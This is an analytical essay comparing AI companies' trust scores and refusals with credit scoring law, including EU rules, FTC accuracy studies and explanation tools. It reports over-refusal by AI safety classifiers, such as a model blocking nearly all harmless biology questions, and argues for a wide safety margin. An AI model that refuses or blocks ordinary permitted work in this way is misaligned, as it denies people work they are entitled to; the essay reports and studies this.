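The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two provisions that seem well suited to trust scores. The first, in effect since February 2025, bans "social scoring" by companies as well as governments. It forbids using AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

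An AI company that counts risky requests on its own service and then restricts that service uses the data in the setting it came from. A user could still argue that a permanent ban for a few misread requests is disproportionate, but applying the prohibition on social scoring would be a drastic way to fix an ordinary mistake. The rating proposed by Hu and colleagues is more open to challenge under that prohibition, because a European company that used it would struggle to explain how a person's family background relates to their question.

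The second provision, Article 86, gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. It is broader than the GDPR in that it applies even if a human made the final decision. The company must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not deciding who may use an AI model. It also excludes biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so checking a selfie against a passport would not count as high-risk.

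The Commission can add uses to the act's high-risk list within the areas the act already names, including access to essential services. To add refusals based on trust scores, it would first have to conclude that access to an AI model is essential in some cases. The duties for high-risk systems are also changing. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that governments had confirmed a compromise on them in May 2026, and the Council of the EU was due to approve it on June 29.

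### Why Europe still wrote special rules for credit

EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive since November 20, 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, applicants can get an explanation, give their side and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects someone must tell them promptly and, if it used automation, inform them of these rights. Applicants don't have to show that the decision was fully automated or that the refusal affected them significantly.

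The directive counts against the view that general rights are sufficient. EU legislators adopted it in October 2023, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, evidently because they thought borrowers needed something more specific. Both Court of Justice rulings on credit scores came later, so the legislators did not yet know how broadly the general rights would apply. Supporters of general rights can answer that the directive only adds detail to principles the GDPR had already established, and that AI refusals may one day need similarly detailed rules. In the meantime, the general rights at least give European users a basis for arguing against a refusal.

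Contesting a decision can take years, though. OQ complained to her regional data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, after SCHUFA said it had already erased the score. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. Even the month allowed for answering a data request is longer than OpenAI's seven-day limits.

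Public enforcement has so far concentrated on matters other than a user's right to reasons or to an appeal. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes the Commission's decision against X, which concerned deceptive design, gaps in X's advertisement archive and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. In a preliminary finding in October 2025, however, the Commission told Meta that its appeals process appeared to break the act because users couldn't submit explanations or evidence.

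Supporters of these rights respond to the complaint about delay by arguing that slow cases help everyone who comes after. The ruling in OQ's case applies to other agencies whose scores play the same role in decisions, and a company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A refused American user has no comparable ruling to cite.

The exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR are narrower than they appear. The regulation's preamble allows national law to authorise automated decisions that keep a service secure. An AI company would want to use that exception, but it would need such a law to rely on. The Court of Justice of the EU held in the SCHUFA judgment that the law must still give people human intervention, a hearing and a way to challenge the result.

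A company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee with real authority read the file and make the decision. A rejection is then no longer solely automated, so neither Article 22 nor the accompanying duty to explain the logic applies. The applicant gets the human judgement that Article 22 is meant to secure, but may know less about the reasons than someone rejected by a machine. A US lender, by contrast, has to give its reasons whether a person or a computer made the decision.

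## The case for judging the request instead of the person

Reasons, corrections and human review help users after a company has judged them a risk. A fourth position is that AI companies should seldom make such judgments. Instead, they should block dangerous requests, whoever sends them, and answer everything else. On the strict version, a company would keep no trust metrics. On a more moderate version, it could ask who a user is for the few kinds of work where it can't tell from the request alone whether to answer, but it couldn't use that information for anything else.

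Judging the request is appealing largely because mistakes do less damage. A user whose request is wrongly refused loses one answer and usually knows which request caused the refusal, whereas a company's mistaken judgment of a person can affect everything they ask afterwards.

### Answering for what other people do

Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, defines statistical profiling as estimating what individuals will do based on the group they can be assigned to. Many trust metrics fit this definition. If new accounts commit more fraud than old ones, a company that distrusts new accounts penalizes honest newcomers for what other newcomers did, and the honest ones can do little about it except wait.

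American lawyers often phrase the objection as a demand to treat people as individuals, especially in cases about race. According to *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2019), the Supreme Court has said almost nothing about what that means. It is hard to define because evidence about one person usually depends on generalisations about others. Liu and Liang (2020), who defend the ideal of respecting individuality, give the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". This suggests that those two people are in a relationship, but only because people outside relationships seldom talk that way.

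Asking for an exploit counts against the sender only because attackers ask for exploits more often than other people do. Classifying requests is therefore also a kind of profiling, since it treats the sender as typical of the people who send such requests.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this requirement allows generalisations but calls for a kind of respect, explained in terms of autonomy. If so, a trust metric should at least take account of what the user has chosen to do. Family background, an input to the rating that Hu and colleagues proposed, fails this test because users don't choose it. But a tester's ten years of responsibly reporting software flaws are a record of choices, and a system that looks only at requests ignores that record.

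Supporters of request screening can reply that the sender at least chose the request, and that blocking it implies nothing about their character. This is a good reason to prefer judging requests, but it doesn't show that judging people is always disrespectful.

The number of flags a user receives may mostly reflect their occupation, so counting flags may be an unfair compromise even though the flags come from the user's own requests. Suppose a penetration tester sends 500 harmless requests a month and a classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, or ten on average. If five flags in a month trigger a restriction, the tester will reach the limit in about 97% of months, assuming the mistakes are unrelated. Someone who sends 500 questions about cooking might never get a flag. Screening each request separately would deny the tester about ten answers a month, while counting the flags could end their access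 to the model.

### Monitoring, and flags that follow people

To score people, a company has to recognise them, keep records of what they did and often find out who they are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case where the company lacked this kind of information. US export controls that took effect on June 12 required it to shut foreign nationals out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. Identity checks could have let Americans keep using the models, but every user would have had to prove their nationality first, including the great majority who had never sent a suspicious request.

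Request screening involves monitoring too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because the rule would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has since designed a system for business customers that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves human review to the customer. An AI company can therefore look for misuse without holding a file on each user itself, at least when the user's employer can hold the records.

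A flag can also affect a person's unrelated work, as can happen with OpenAI's extra checks. If flags applied only to the subject that triggered them, the misjudged tester could still use the model to write invoices.

This limit is harder to defend for someone who has done something serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, probably freelancers in Russia, who used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In such cases, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the people involved and shares its findings with other companies whose products they also used. If it had judged only the requests, it would have blocked the drone software but kept helping with the freelance work, which few people would want.

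The weapons projects in Anthropic's account also ran over many sessions, and sometimes no single session showed the full purpose. A company that considers each request in isolation can miss such a project. Supporters of request screening probably have to let the company connect requests when it investigates serious harm, even if they forbid it to score everyone else.

### When the same request can be lawful or criminal

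The best reply to this whole position is that some requests are harmful or harmless depending on who sends them. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission, and a criminal does much the same thing without it. In a post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic argues that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The post divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

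| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
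| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

Penetration testers' daily work falls in the second row. Even a classifier that recognises this work perfectly can't tell a tester from a criminal, so a company that doesn't check who its users are must help both or refuse both. Anthropic refused both, and it also blocks some techniques in the first row that defenders regularly use, because it thinks attackers gain much more from them.

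Legitimate research in biology can also require working with dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

A trust score is a poor guide to authorisation. A respected security tester has no right to attack a company that hasn't hired them, and an unknown tester may have a signed contract. An AI company could instead judge the request by asking for evidence about the job, such as the client's consent, and let the permission expire when the job ends. But someone would have to check each contract with the client, and a tester with a new client every week may prefer to prove their identity once.

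### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers also block many requests that the company believes are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The costs of a wrongful refusal, $R$, and a wrongful approval, $M$, also show why a company would do this deliberately. If $p$ is the probability that a particular request is harmful, blocking it makes sense when

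$$pM > (1-p)R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+M}$$

If $M$ is 1,000 times $R$, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, almost every borderline request it blocks is innocent. Rerouting users to a weaker model lowers the threshold further, because they lose less than if they got no answer. This makes $R$ smaller, so the company can justify blocking more requests.

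Knowing who is asking changes $p$. Suppose one in 200 people who send a certain request is an attacker, so $p$ is 0.5% and the company blocks the request. If a vetting scheme accepts 90% of the honest senders and 5% of the attackers, only about one in 3,600 of the people it accepts is an attacker, and the company can answer them. No classifier could achieve this by reading the request if both groups send the same words. But the gain depends on how well the vetting excludes attackers. A scheme that mainly checks that passports are genuine would achieve much less, because an attacker can have a genuine passport.

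### What broad screening cost at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but narrowing the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up the same fallback.

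Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people seldom ask about biology or hacking, so the average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for those who do. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The same change in scoring lowered its result on the firm's overall index by only about a fifth of a percentage point, so the burden fell almost entirely on people in a few fields.

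A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests how coarse the biology classifier was. It put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
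| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for precise rates, but the classifier evidently wasn't separating schoolwork from dangerous research. The result for computer security seems to contradict Vals AI's, perhaps because the exam questions cover concepts, while the firm's tests require the model to carry out security tasks.

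Anthropic reported that its classifiers stepped in, rightly or wrongly, in about 5% of all sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US misread this as a "roughly 5% false-positive rate" and described tests in which legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often. Security teams should expect a higher rate than the average across all sessions.

The export controls had followed a report from Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

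Some evidence suggests that the broad screening worked. In its September account of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos models, only on weaker ones. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and attackers may have preferred models with looser safeguards.

### How far the wrongful blocks fell

On August 7, Anthropic released a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail, then consulted experts and retrained the system. In its tests, rerouting of biology-related requests fell by about 85%. Most of the gain went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and to clinicians. Fable 5 still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers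 couldn't use it for much of their work.

The cybersecurity classifiers improved in September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change, because Anthropic now let Fable find software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. That change would reduce interventions even if the classifiers got no better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones.

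Both percentages are large reductions on any reading, but neither is a false-positive rate, so nobody can work out from them what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic's announcement describes the 60% as a fall in false positives and also as a fall in interventions, which include correct blocks. It applies the 85% to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology-related rerouting.

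The safeguards continued to affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

Commercial pressure may have helped to reduce the number of blocks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This supports the argument that companies have their own reasons to correct mistakes, at least when the mistakes annoy many paying customers at once.

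### Who still needs an identity check

Since August, a patient who wants a blood test explained has been much less likely to need more than an ordinary Fable account. Better classifiers help such people without identifying them. A virologist still has to apply to an access programme to get what Fable withholds. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions it has vetted.

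Coarse screening therefore leads more people to seek vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) encouraged all security teams doing legitimate work to apply for verification so that they would meet fewer blocks on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. Applying is formally optional, but a team whose routine requests keep being blocked has little choice. A broader safety margin blocks more harmless work, so more people have to identify themselves to do it.

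Anthropic has also tried limiting what a user can get out of a model. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer can't prompt the model directly to write an exploit. This lets a company offer some of the benefits of a restricted model without trusting each user with the model itself. It works for a team that wants to fix its own software, but a penetration tester may need the exploit to show a client that an attack is possible. In that case, even with a restricted product or a more accurate classifier, the company still needs to know who is asking and whether the client agreed.

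## How often the underlying judgements are wrong

The value of a right to contest a refusal depends partly on what share of refused users are innocent. Explanations and appeals mostly help the wrong people if nearly all refused users are attackers, but if most are honest, a company that won't reconsider is mainly turning away customers it has misjudged. AI companies haven't published the figures needed to tell which is the case, but arithmetic shows that even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

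### When abuse is rare

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a company has 10 million users and 0.1% of them, or 10,000 people, are abusers. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest users. It therefore flags 9,500 abusers and 49,950 honest people, so 84% of the people it flags are innocent. This happens because honest users outnumber abusers 999 to 1, so even 0.5% of them is a larger group than all the abusers.

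If $\pi$ is the share of users who are abusers, $d$ the share of abusers the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest users it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{innocent share of flagged users} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}$$

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Abusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 49,950 | 84% |
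| 1% of users are abusers | 95,000 | 49,500 | 34% |
| 0.01% of users are abusers | 950 | 49,995 | 98% |
| Detector catches every abuser | 10,000 | 49,950 | 83% |
| Detector catches half the abusers | 5,000 | 49,950 | 91% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.05% of honest users | 9,500 | 4,995 | 34% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% of honest users | 9,500 | 999 | 10% |

Catching more abusers hardly changes the share of flagged users who are innocent. Wrongly flagging fewer honest users lowers that share a great deal, but the detector would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,050 honest users for most flagged users to be abusers.

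The share of abusers also depends on whom the company is checking. Attackers have reason to apply for a tier with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards, so they may be much more common among applicants than among users overall. The same detector could then be right about most of the applicants it flags but wrong about most of the other users it flags.

Human review can greatly reduce the share of flagged people who are innocent. Suppose a reviewer clears 90% of the honest people in the original example and mistakenly clears 5% of the abusers. That leaves 4,995 honest people and 9,025 abusers, so the innocent share falls from 84% to 36%. But this assumes the reviewer has information the detector lacked. A reviewer who reads only the same few prompts will probably repeat many of the detector's mistakes.

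The detector isn't necessarily unreasonable just because 84% of the people it flags are innocent. The company burdens about five honest users for each abuser it stops, which may be acceptable for a brief extra check but is much harder to defend for a ban. The company could also truthfully advertise that its detector is right about 99.5% of honest users, so anyone quoting an accuracy figure has to specify whether it describes all honest users or only the people flagged.

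### What the FTC found in credit reports

The evidence on credit is much better, because Congress ordered the FTC in 2003 to study the accuracy of credit reports. The main results are in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012).

The FTC's pilot studies had attracted too many people with good credit, whose reports tend to contain fewer errors. For the main study, it drew names at random from the databases of the three national credit bureaus, sent extra invitations to people with low scores and offered them $75 instead of $25. The final 1,001 participants closely matched the national spread of scores. But only 3.9% of the people invited took part, and those who already suspected an error may have been more likely to join. The FTC compared participants with people who had not responded and expected any bias to be modest.

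Participants went through their credit reports, usually one from each bureau, by phone with a trained associate. The associate cleared up misunderstandings, such as an unfamiliar company name on a real account, and wrote dispute letters about suspected errors that could affect a score, which the participants signed and posted. After at least eight weeks, the researchers obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, then recalculated the score on a saved copy of the original report, changing only the disputed items. This kept ordinary events, such as a new card balance, from affecting the comparison.

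| Result | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| At least one score changed | 129 | 13% |
| At least one score moved to a better tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

The last row matters most to a borrower. In May 2012, the interest rate on a five-year car loan could be as low as 3.7% a year for someone in FICO's best tier and as high as 17.3% for someone scoring between 500 and 589. Most of the corrections were too small to make such a difference. For more than half of the people whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points, though 27 people gained over 50 points on at least one report.

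The 5.2% depends on where the tiers begin and end. The FTC counted 37 people instead of 52 when it used the broader score ranges that the CFPB had used in another study. Lenders also often combine a person's three scores, which makes an error at one bureau matter less. In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy of U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) pointed out that 4.1% of the FTC's participants had a score change of at least 30 points on one report, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three.

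The number of changed entries that were wrong is also uncertain. Because bureaus must correct or delete whatever they can't verify, some people probably had accurate information removed. Others may have disputed real errors without getting them corrected. The bureaus changed nothing for 56 of the 262 people and left at least one disputed item unchanged for another 109, a group the FTC returned to in a 2015 follow-up. If the bureaus had accepted every allegation, scores would have risen on 12% of all reports instead of about 7%.

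The study provides little evidence about mistakes in people's favour, because participants mostly disputed negative entries. Correcting the errors lowered the score on only 16 of the 2,968 reports, which the FTC considered almost certainly an undercount.

### Why the industry's figure was lower

*U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (May 2011) had a much more reassuring result, finding that corrections moved just 0.5% of reports to a better tier. Turner, Walker and Varghese wrote it for the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a private research group. The credit bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), paid for the study but describes it as "independent".

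It is tempting to set this 0.5% beside the FTC's 5.2% and conclude that the industry's figure was ten times too low. But PERC counted reports and the FTC's 5.2% counts people, who usually have three reports each and so have three chances of an error. Counting reports in both studies narrows the gap:

| Share of all reports examined | PERC | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Participant disputed something that could affect the score | 5.4% | 19.3% |
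| Score rose after the dispute | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Score rose by more than 25 points | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Score moved to a better tier | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how many people disputed the errors they found. PERC gave its participants a written guide and left them to file disputes themselves, and only about two-thirds of those who spotted a possible error confirmed doing so. In the FTC's study, where the associates had already written the letters, 91% confirmed posting them. Turner and colleagues calculated that if PERC's other participants had disputed with the same success, scores would have risen on 6.4% of reports, close to the FTC's 6.6%. That estimate may be too high, because when PERC asked people why they didn't plan to dispute, 61% said that the error was unimportant or that they weren't sure it was an error.

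PERC also recruited from a market research panel without knowing anyone's credit score, and its sample included too many people with good credit. About 53% of its participants scored above 800 on the scale it used, compared with 42% of people nationally. It used a different brand of score, with different tiers, than the FTC did, which may help explain why its adjusted share of reports that changed tier, 1.2%, is still well below the FTC's 2.2%.

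Critics suspected that the bureaus had influenced the result. PERC replied in its *General Response to Criticisms* that two of the three bureaus couldn't tell which disputes came from participants, and that outcomes at the third were no different. Special treatment therefore probably doesn't explain the result. PERC also argued that coaching might put off people who were embarrassed about their finances, but about 4% of those invited took part in each study. The FTC's figures are the better guide, because its sample looked more like the population and its participants had help. PERC's are useful for estimating how many errors go unchallenged when people don't have help.

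### Wrong data, wrong predictions and wrong thresholds

The FTC's study measured how often the data about a person were wrong. It did not count cases in which a lender turned away a good borrower on the basis of accurate data.

Disputes are designed to correct wrong data. Someone can check whether a loan on a person's file belongs to a namesake, and an AI company could check whether its identity vendor misread a passport or whether a thief sent the requests that led to a ban. Such errors accumulate as a company uses more sources. Turner and colleagues describe a bureau that collects data from ten lenders, each with a mistake in 1% of its records. Nearly 10% of the bureau's files then contain a mistake. An AI company that combines many account signals might predict misuse better, but it would also hold false data about more of its users.

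A prediction can be wrong even if every entry in the file is true. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a group in which 15% would default. Of every 100 people it refuses, 85 would have repaid, although its estimate for the group was right. These 85 have no false entry to dispute. They need to appeal against the decision by giving the lender information it didn't have, such as proof of a new job. A penetration tester refused by an AI system might similarly produce a client's written permission. A classifier's mistaken flag is also a wrong prediction, even though the company stores it as data.

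A threshold can be too strict even if the data and the prediction are sound. In PERC's study, one correction raised a score from 899 to 900, which moved the report up a tier under two of the sets of tiers PERC used. Someone far from any cut-off could gain 90 points and get the same loan as before. The FTC observed that lenders lose more when a borrower defaults than when they miss a good customer. Lenders, like AI companies, therefore have a reason to set strict thresholds. An appeal may win one user an exception, but other users with the same record will face the same threshold until the company changes its policy.

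A right to dispute data would not help most of the 49,950 honest people in the hypothetical example, because their records would be accurate and the detector's mistake would be about what they intended.

### The fault in OpenAI's verification process

In August 2026, OpenAI made a mistake that affected many users at once. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several people reported losing Daybreak Blue access without warning on August 19. One had been approved on August 11 and had changed nothing since. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. OpenAI acknowledges this verification fault in its troubleshooting guide and calls it "our error".

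OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts this involved or what the fault was. The fault may have let in people who didn't qualify, so that the removals corrected earlier mistakes, or it may have cancelled valid approvals, wrongly shutting out people OpenAI had already vetted. The guide's description of correcting the process and removing access fits the first possibility slightly better but doesn't rule out the second.

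Some users had more trouble when they reapplied. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who had held access for over a month, lost it, followed OpenAI's instructions to reapply and got the same refusal message as the forum researcher. By the user's own account, support called this a "definitive eligibility result". Another user reported failing three times, after which the page would no longer let them start. These unverified anecdotes can't show how often reapplying failed, partly because people who got their access back easily had little reason to post. OpenAI's staff also cautioned in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* that the symptoms people described could have different causes.

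Users who could see only their own accounts were unlikely to diagnose the fault. One poster suspected a system error only because several approved users had lost access at about the same time. A sudden cluster of complaints can therefore help a company find a fault that no single complaint would reveal. But OpenAI's admission did not restore anyone's access.

### What an audit would have to measure

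No provider appears to publish error rates for its decisions about users. OpenAI doesn't report how often its verification wrongly fails people, and Anthropic's figures on ban appeals cover only the users who appealed. Companies and testers report refusal rates for classifiers per request, not per user.

Past credit research shows why complaints are a poor basis for estimating error rates. In 1992, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen studied refused applicants for the credit bureaus' trade association. According to the FTC, 8% of them asked for their credit report, and 3% of those who asked got the refusal reversed. This suggests that errors caused 0.24% of refusals, but only if everyone who didn't check their report was refused for reasons other than an error. At the other extreme, the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, had people check their own reports and found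 mistakes in 79% of them, including trivial ones. Neither sample was representative.

An auditor should therefore choose decisions at random, whether or not anyone complained. In the hypothetical example, a random sample of about 200 flagged accounts would be enough to estimate the innocent share to within about five percentage points. The auditor could combine that estimate with the total number of flags to work out what share of all honest users the company wrongly flags.

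Random sampling is a poor way to find abusers whom the detector misses. There are 500 of them among more than 9.9 million unflagged accounts, or about one in 20,000, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The auditor could instead hire people to pose as attackers and count how many get through. Turner and colleagues suggested a similar test for credit reports, in which researchers would add false entries and see whether consumers noticed them. The result would be rough, because these testers may behave differently from real attackers.

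Deciding who is innocent is also hard. Reviewers would need to read the flagged requests, ask the user what they were for and check any evidence, such as a contract. They shouldn't know whether the company had flagged an account, so the auditor would have to mix in some unflagged ones. Some cases would stay unclear, so the auditor could report a range, as the FTC did. It estimated that between 9.7% and 21% of people had an error. The lower figure counts only people for whom the bureaus resolved every disputed item, while the higher one counts anyone for whom they changed at least one. Reading private conversations also requires safeguards. The FTC had outside contractors handle participants' names, so its staff never learned who they were.

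A lender can test its predictions by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. An AI company could do something similar with minor measures, for instance by lifting some seven-day limits early and watching for misuse, but it could hardly test its refusals to help attack power grids this way.

FICO's method of rescoring a saved file would work for AI accounts too. The auditor could keep a copy of the account's record, correct a mistaken item and run the decision again to see whether the mistake had caused the user to lose access. Running the same files at different thresholds would show how many honest users a looser threshold would spare from refusal and how many known abusers it would let through.

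## Whether explanations help honest users more than abusers

An explanation that could help a penetration tester correct a mistaken restriction on their OpenAI account could also help an attacker avoid detection next time. In the earlier example, with 1% attackers and a harm ratio of 1,000 to one, explanations had to help honest users at about ten times the rate they helped attackers. Nobody has published either rate for an AI company. However, lenders have given reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and researchers have studied how lenders produce those reasons, whether acting on them works and how people exploit what they learn.

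### How a lender works out its reasons

The simplest credit scores come from a scorecard, which assigns points for each factor and adds them up. The lender finds the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from a reference value and ranking the shortfalls. According to Blattner and Spiess's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the commentary on Regulation B lets the lender set the reference value using the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, the average for all applicants, or another method that gives much the same results.

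In this invented example, the pass mark is 235 and the applicant scores 180.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 75 | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| Card balances | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
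| Time in current job | 45 | 40 | −5 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 240 | 60 | 285 | 105 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the main reason is card balances, and late payments come third. If it compares the applicant with everyone, late payments come first. A lender that gives four reasons would list the same factors either way. One that gives only two could truthfully cite either card balances and account age or late payments and card balances, depending on the comparison. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

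The applicant needs 55 more points. Having the same card balances as people who barely passed would add 25. Also matching their account age, which may take years, would bring the total to 225, but that is still too low.

### Why complex models produce competing reasons

Subtraction works for a scorecard because each factor has a separate effect. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model takes off 40 points if someone has both high card balances and many recent credit applications. Fixing either problem recovers all 40 points. If the model instead takes off 40 points when someone has one or both of these problems, an applicant with both has to fix both to recover any points.

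A common way to divide the 40 points is to calculate *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. The lender imagines fixing the factors in every possible order and averages the points each one adds. Each factor gets 20 points under both models, so the applicant would receive identical reasons, even though fixing a single factor would be enough under one model and useless under the other. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposed this kind of calculation for lenders. On an ordinary scorecard, the calculation gives the same answer as subtraction.

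Overlapping inputs are another reason explanation tools give different results. A scorecard might have one entry for missed mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model has separate entries for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools can then pick different entries for the same problem.

It is also unclear how to check whether a reason is accurate. If a lender using the model that penalises either problem cites only card balances, that explanation passes one standard test, because the balances are enough to produce the low score. It fails another, because the score doesn't recover once the balances are fixed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. The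 second test seems more useful for a refused user, since it is closer to what the user wants to know.

### Tests of explanation tools for lending

Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, worked with the nonprofit FinRegLab to test the tools on real credit records. They took 3,000 people who would have been refused a credit card because a model estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Five companies, and the researchers using four open-source tools, then identified four reasons for each refusal.

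The researchers checked the reasons in two ways. For each refused person, they found someone else with nearly the same values on the four cited factors and looked at whether the model approved that person. If the four factors explain the refusal, the model should seldom approve the second person. They also changed the four factors, mostly for the better, and counted how many refused people would then pass. The table shows average results for the more complex models. SHAP is a popular tool that estimates Shapley values, and LIME approximates the complex model with a simple one for cases similar to the applicant's.

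| Source of the four reasons | Similar people approved | Refused people who pass after the changes | Reasons two tools have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much each factor raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| Four factors chosen at random | 33% | 2% | |

LIME was barely better than chance here, although it did much better on a simple model. One company used SHAP less well. It ranked factors by the size of their effect, whether they helped or hurt the applicant, so a factor that helped can be listed as a reason for refusal. The choice of tool therefore matters a great deal, and a refused person cannot tell which one the lender used.

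Even the good tools disagreed on more than half the reasons. The disagreement shrank when the researchers grouped related factors, such as different measures of card balances, so the broad labels on real denial notices may hide some of it. The researchers could not test those labels directly because the data was masked.

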